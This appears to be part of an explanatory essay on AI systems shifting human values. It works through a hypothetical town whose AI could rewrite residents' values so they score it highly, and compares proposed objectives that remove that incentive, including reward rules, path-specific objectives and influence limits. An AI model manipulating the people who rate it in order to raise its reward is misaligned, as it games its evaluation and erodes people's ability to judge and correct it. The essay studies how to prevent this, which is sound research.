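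Neither outcome requires anyone's values to change. Disempowered people could remain furious about their position and have no means of improving it, whereas people with rewritten values could keep all their votes and money and use them to preserve their situation. Disempowerment and rewritten values could also reinforce each other. A culture produced largely by AI will influence what people want, and people who have learned to want only comfort and company from machines will not fight for their influence over governments or firms. They would then lose whatever influence they had left, even though no single system had rewritten their values.

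Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell below its current level, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. This is convincing if self-government is valuable in itself or if people have ends they can no longer pursue, but less convincing if welfare consists only of satisfaction. The paper's definition of alignment doesn't resolve this, because it calls a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. By that definition, a culture that trained people to want whatever it supplied would be almost perfectly aligned. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that culture shapes preferences, and reply that one can still study how it affects people's welfare. But that requires choosing between conflicting theories of welfare.

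It is also hard to say when a gradual catastrophe happens. Suppose the expected value of the future falls by 2% a year. No single year's loss comes near a threshold of 50%, but after 35 years more than half the value is gone. One can treat the whole 35 years as a single event, or follow Ord, who dates a slow disaster such as extreme climate change to the point of no return. With changing values, that point might come when too few people were left who both disliked the direction of events and had enough influence to change it, and those living through it would probably not recognise it.

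*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives rather than measurements, and it assumes that AI will eventually replace people in nearly every role. Voters who dislike what they see could demand laws to slow that replacement. Kulveit and colleagues answer that firms profiting from AI will use their money to influence both laws and public opinion. It is uncertain how far those firms would succeed, but they would have an easier time if the public had become less likely to be dissatisfied.

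### How laws and company policies would classify it

Official definitions of catastrophe are mostly based on deaths, injuries and financial losses. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that an advanced AI model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Rewriting the values of everyone in a town, or in the whole world, would meet neither threshold if it left people healthy and their property intact.

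European rules address influence more directly. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban could apply even if there were only one victim, so the town would not be too small for it to cover. But a regulator would have to show that residents who report 95 out of 100 have suffered significant harm, and the company's lawyers could cite every welfare theory on which the residents have not. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lists "harmful manipulation" among the large-scale risks that its signatories must assess. This risk concerns the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers.

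Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it watches for in its most advanced models. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the critical level for manipulation at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, where this could reasonably result in severe additional harm. Google calls this level exploratory and the research behind it new.

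To test for such abilities, Google DeepMind (2026) measures people's attitudes, randomly assigns them to a comparison group without AI or to a model that steers them more or less explicitly, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour again. This could detect a model that is good at changing minds, but like the persuasion experiments described earlier, it would not by itself distinguish a changed opinion from a changed value.

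A model that could rewrite values would almost certainly also be able to change beliefs and behaviour, so it could reach Google's level. It is less clear that anyone would classify what happened in the town as harmful manipulation. Google treats harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, which it defines as a threat actor using a model to cause harm, and the town has no threat actor, since its designers wanted people to be satisfied. The framework deals separately with misaligned models, but that part concerns models that might significantly undermine human control. The AI in the town could do what it did while the residents remained free to switch it off but had no wish to.

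Google also recommends only moderately strict protection against the theft of a highly manipulative model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That assumption is fair for a propaganda campaign, which its targets may come to resent, but poor for rewritten values. If people's values change slowly, they have time to respond only until they stop objecting to the change.

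## Rules meant to stop an AI from changing its judges

A legal ban on manipulation is enforced only if someone complains or investigates, and people whose values an AI has changed may do neither. Designers could instead choose an objective under which the AI gains nothing by changing anyone's values. They would need a rule that is precise enough to use in training but still lets the AI cure diseases, teach and give advice, all of which change people to some extent.

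### Eight rules applied to the town

Carroll and colleagues compared eight candidate rules that differ in which version of a person judges the AI's actions. Let *R*(*t*, θ) be the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to what happens in year *t*. She starts in state θ₀, is in θ_t in year *t*, and ends in θ_H after the *H* years the AI plans for. Let *p*_t(θ) be the probability that she would be in state θ in year *t* if the AI did nothing, and let *V*(plan, θ) be the total score she would give a plan over all the years if she judged it in state θ. When outcomes are uncertain, the AI uses averages.

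| Rule | Whose judgment counts | Formula | Choice in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's in each year, as it happens | Maximise Σ *R*(*t*, θ_t) | Rewriting, from five years on |
| Final | The person's at the end, for every year | Maximise Σ *R*(*t*, θ_H) | Rewriting |
| Initial | The person's at the start, for every year | Maximise Σ *R*(*t*, θ₀) | Repair |
| Natural shifts | That of the person she would have become without the AI | Maximise Σ_t Σ_θ *p*_t(θ) *R*(*t*, θ) | Repair |
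| Constrained | The person's in each year, but the AI must leave her development as it would have been | Maximise Σ *R*(*t*, θ_t), with each θ_t as likely as under inaction | Repair, if it changes nobody |
| Myopic | The person's now, for this year only | Maximise *R*(*t*, θ_t) | Repair |
| Privileged | That of one state, θ*, which the designers consider correct | Maximise Σ *R*(*t*, θ*) | Depends on θ* |
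| Unambiguously desirable | That of every state she could reach | *V*(plan, θ) ≥ *V*(nothing, θ) for every θ | Neither |

Final reward always favours rewriting, because the rewritten residents also score the year in which they objected. Over ten years, rewriting gets 950 and repair gets 750. Real-time reward counts the objection once, as a 10, and the later scores of 95 outweigh it from the fifth year. Residents who hated the idea could give it a much lower score, such as −1,000, but residents with the new values could then raise their own scores, and neither side would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting between a person's earlier and later selves.

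Under initial reward, repair scores 750 points over ten years and rewriting scores 100. The natural-shifts rule also favours repair if people's values would have stayed much the same without the AI. Under myopic reward, repair scores 75 and rewriting scores 10, provided people answer the survey before the rewriting takes effect. Under privileged reward, the decision rests with whoever picks θ*, and extrapolated volition is one attempt to pick it well.

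Read literally, the constrained rule would forbid the repair that keeps a resident's attic dry, because a cognitive state includes beliefs and moods, and hers changes when she notices that the attic is dry. In most of the paper's examples, the only plan the rule allows is to do nothing.

Under the last rule, the AI may act only if every version of a person would consider the result at least as good as inaction. Repair fails because it scores 30 by the new values, while doing nothing scores 40. Rewriting fails because it scores 10 by the old values, while doing nothing scores 50. The AI therefore couldn't cure anyone's illness, because people who want only rest would dislike the clinic appointments. Nobody in the town has those values yet, and they count only because the AI could produce them. The rule would thus allow an AI to mend people's roofs only if it lacked the power to rewrite their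 values.

The rule also has a loophole if the AI can change its plan over time. Suppose it repairs the town for eight years and rewrites people for the last two. If the yearly scores add up, this plan gets 620 by the old values, against 500 for doing nothing, and 430 by the new values, against 400, so it passes. Carroll and colleagues also require that no other permitted plan be better by one set of values without being worse by another. Doing nothing fails that requirement, so the AI would have to rewrite people eventually. Designers could close the loophole by applying the rule to each year separately, but then the AI would have to do nothing every year.

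### Derek, Bob and the missing baseline

Initial reward works well in the town case, but it fails in a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, although his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would hate being one.

An assistant that maximises initial reward pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, because only his original ambition counts. He loses 10 points at every step by his later judgment. The rule ignores changes in what he wants, but the AI still causes them, because reaching his original goal changes him. The natural-shifts and myopic rules also push him into poetry, while the real-time reward rule, which ruins the town, does not. Carroll and colleagues consider the push a failure but accept that readers may disagree. Someone who thinks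 a great ambition is worth some misery might do so.

Initial values can also be bad. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI arrives, an AI optimizing initial reward would keep showing them to him and try to draw him back if he lost interest. A therapy chatbot trained on a user's present judgments might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the user would otherwise have questioned. If a town had adopted such an AI in 1800, it might still have slavery.

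The natural-shifts rule avoids some of this by letting people's judgments develop as they would have done anyway. But an AI following it wouldn't help those judgments develop any better than that, and someone has to work out what would have happened without the AI. This is hard even for a recommender, because it has to show its users something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat real news as the default because a site that ranked items by users' votes would probably show it, and they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

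The baseline can also get worse once people depend on the AI. If it has run the town's clinics for ten years, "doing nothing" might mean closing them. Suppose inaction then scored only 5 by both the old and the new values. Repair and rewriting would each score higher by both, so the rule that had forbidden them would now permit either. The baseline therefore has to be a reasonable alternative, such as human doctors running the clinics, rather than simply what would happen if someone switched the AI off.

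These rules fail even when they are stated precisely. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if an AI keeps a full record of what has happened, designers can turn any rule that scores whole histories into an ordinary fixed objective. The difficulty is choosing the rule. A formula that uses only people's scores must treat Bob the same as Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer, so it will get one of them wrong. Telling them apart requires information about the influence itself, and someone has to decide which information matters.

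### Russell's answer

Stuart Russell's proposal would deal with part of Derek's problem. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of his book *Human Compatible*, Russell wants machines to consider people's preferences between whole future lives, as if each person had watched a film of each possible life and picked one. Derek would see himself hating life as a poet and might choose something else. The townspeople would presumably choose the film of the repaired town. This improves on initial reward because the person choosing can consider how she will feel later.

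But the designers still have to decide *when* she chooses, because people who watched the films after the rewriting would pick rest. According to the summary, nobody could take in every life open to her, so an AI would also have to simplify the options, and it isn't clear how.

According to the summary, Russell would stop a machine from making people's preferences easier to satisfy by having it pursue the preferences themselves and not a proxy for them. That would rule out falsifying the survey, because a false entry satisfies nobody. The machine could still rewrite the residents' preferences, because they would then really prefer rest. To rule that out, "human preferences" would have to mean the ones people had before the AI influenced them, or would have had without its influence, which brings back the problems of lock-in and the baseline.

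Russell wants machines to start out uncertain about what people prefer, which would lead them to ask people and to let people switch them off. This is a useful safeguard early on. But a machine could also reduce its uncertainty by making everyone want the same simple thing, so uncertainty alone doesn't remove the incentive to change what people want.

### Removing the credit for changed preferences

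In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to avoid having to say which preferences are good. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. People's preferences are delicate in this sense. The paper's method gives an AI no reason to manipulate the delicate part.

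Imagine a diagram with four boxes: the AI's action, the state of the town, what people want, and the score. Arrows run from the action to the state of the town and to what people want, and from each of those to the score. Another arrow runs from the state of the town to what people want, since living in a dry house may change someone. Under an ordinary objective, the AI gets credit for its effects along every route to the score. A *path-specific objective* removes the credit for any route that passes through what people want. Designers choose a default action, such as doing nothing, and score each possible action *a* as

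score(*a*) = *U*(town as it would be under *a*, preferences as they would be under the default)

where *U* is the score that people with those preferences would give to that town. In the town case, rewriting gets 10, because the AI has to use the preferences people would have had without it. Repair gets 75, so the AI mends the roofs.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. A path-specific agent calculates as if he would still be blocking the path, so pushing him gains it nothing, and it takes the long path. If he has already fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short path. A path-specific AI would likewise respond to changes in people's values that it had no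 incentive to cause. Because it has no general instruction to keep people as they are, it is less likely to lock in old values than an AI that maximises initial reward.

The result depends on the default chosen for people's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating how those preferences would develop under a policy the designers trust, assuming a simple rule for how they normally drift, or holding them fixed. They consider simulation the most principled choice, but it requires a good model of the people. Experiments alone can't measure effects that unfold over several steps, because nobody can observe a town that the AI has repaired but whose residents' preferences have developed as if it had not.

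The method also removes the AI's *blame* for changing people. An assistant that judged poetry by Derek's present ambition would push him towards it and ignore that he would come to hate it. If it updated his preferences before each decision, it would at least stop pushing once he was miserable.

People's preferences can also change as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of their method in a simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But the drift continued, because even random recommendations changed the simulated users, and accurate ones changed them faster.

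The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence does little harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They give the example of a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. Those beliefs would be less stable if one AI chose most of what people read and heard.

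### Limits on how far an AI may change someone

Side effects matter less if designers limit the total amount of change, whatever its cause. Kanwal and Tran propose such a limit in *Constructive Alignment*. They compare a person's preferences under the AI with her preferences under a baseline:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average preferences at time *t* with the AI, average preferences at time *t* under the baseline)

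Here *d* is some measure of distance. The AI must keep Δ(*t*) below a limit δ at every step and keep the sum of all the Δ(*t*) below a budget *B*. Suppose the distance between the town's old and new values is 100 and δ is 5. The AI could then move people at most a twentieth of the way, even if it changed them only slightly each year, because Δ(*t*) measures distance from the baseline, not from last year's values.

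Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits how far someone is from the baseline at any moment. A sudden shift of 5 is as acceptable as a gradual one. To limit speed, they would have to cap the change in Δ from one step to the next. The formula also compares averages, so if preferences are positions on a scale, it might show no change when an AI is equally likely to push someone towards either extreme. *B* penalises lasting effects, because a shift of 5 that persists for twenty years uses up 100 points of the budget. A tutor who gave a child a permanent love of books would use some of the budget every year.

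The larger problem is that an AI can't observe preferences directly. It has to infer them from behaviour, feedback and language, which also reflect moods and beliefs. A limit strict enough to catch slow changes in values might also catch brief shifts like the one Rahman and colleagues found. For cases where nobody can observe preferences, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would choose in some fixed situation. That could work for choosing a video, but it is hard to design one situation that shows whether someone still cares about her mother.

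They leave the distance measure, the baseline and the limits to future research. The baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others. They also accept that staying close to a no-intervention baseline is wrong when people's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination.

Their proposal has four other constraints, but most of them wouldn't protect the town. One limits conflict between a person's short-term wants and her deeper values, and people who want only rest have little such conflict. Another requires her to look back at the end and endorse what happened, which the residents do. A third forbids the AI from making her factual beliefs less accurate, but it can change what people value without telling them anything false. The fourth requires the AI to preserve people's options when it is unsure what they want. That might protect the residents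 at first, but it would matter less once they all wanted the same easily recognised thing. The town's protection therefore depends mainly on the limit on influence, which is also the constraint that depends most directly on measuring how far people have changed.

### Replacing preferences with standards of conduct

A good family doctor doesn't treat a patient's complaint by trying to make her stop caring about her health. The doctor doesn't need a formula for combining the patient's earlier and later preferences to know this, because it is part of what people expect of a doctor. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI should be aligned with standards of this kind. On this view, a system with a narrow task should meet the standards for that task, a general assistant should meet those of a good assistant, and the people affected should negotiate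 and agree on the standards.

They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or pretend to know the best answer when her options are hard to compare. It lets her values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them, and it considers other people too. In the town, this would rule out rewriting people's values as a method, however highly anyone later scored the result, but would allow the AI to repair roofs and cure diseases even if people changed somewhat as a consequence.

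Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers are already doing something like this without describing it that way. When raters compare a chatbot's answers, they usually judge how helpful, harmless and truthful each one is, not which they would enjoy most. Their choices are evidence about that standard rather than the target itself.

This standard better describes what people want from an assistant, but if developers reward a model whenever raters say it behaved well, the model can still gain by changing what raters consider good behaviour. The standard also forbids manipulation without saying exactly what manipulation is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to distinguish legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones.

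*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tries to make that distinction easier by representing values in more detail. A list of preferences records that someone ranks A above B, but not whether she does so from conviction, social pressure or addiction. The paper proposes *thick models of value*, which also record what a value is for, how it relates to her other values and what would count as improving it. On one such account, a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or fills a gap. Clara could explain what her earlier idea of honesty had missed, but the townspeople would find it much harder to explain how they had corrected an error or filled a gap when they stopped caring about their children.

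Edelman and colleagues describe a trial of a related method called Moral Graph Elicitation. People were interviewed by a language model about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The questions were about what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, so that their answers would be more than slogans for or against abortion. Someone who had wanted to quote the Bible might, on reflection, care about whether the girl could talk to mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought that both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

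That is encouraging evidence that people who disagree can accept a common procedure. But the procedure relies on people's judgments of what is wiser, and townspeople whose values the AI had changed might sincerely say that giving up ambition and worry had made them wiser. The procedure would protect them only if they made those judgments before the AI influenced them, or if outsiders took part. Edelman and colleagues say that this kind of modelling is still mostly theoretical, and that how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation is an open research question.

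### Written guidelines for models

AI companies also give their models written principles. Edelman and colleagues discuss Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec. In Constitutional AI, a model uses a list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and developers then train it on the revisions. Written principles can forbid a way of influencing people outright, however well the result would score. The public can also easily read and argue about them.

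Edelman and colleagues object that plain text leaves too much to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to be helpful could provide them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Each could count as helping. Developers who add "but be safe" after an accident may find that the model refuses to give any medical advice.

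An instruction never to manipulate users would leave similar gaps. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her care less about her career. Its help might support a change she has wanted for years or reinforce a passing mood after a bad week, and a single conversation may not provide enough evidence to tell which. More detailed guidelines could have it ask what she hopes to gain, mention what she might lose, and avoid pressing her if she changes her mind. Those steps would give her much of the control that Ammann's account of legitimate change requires.

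Someone must also check whether the model follows its guidelines. Raters can look for threats, false statements and flattery in a conversation, but they could easily miss gradual influence. Raters who have relied on the model for years may have picked up their standards for acceptable influence from it, so a company would also need raters who have had little contact with it.
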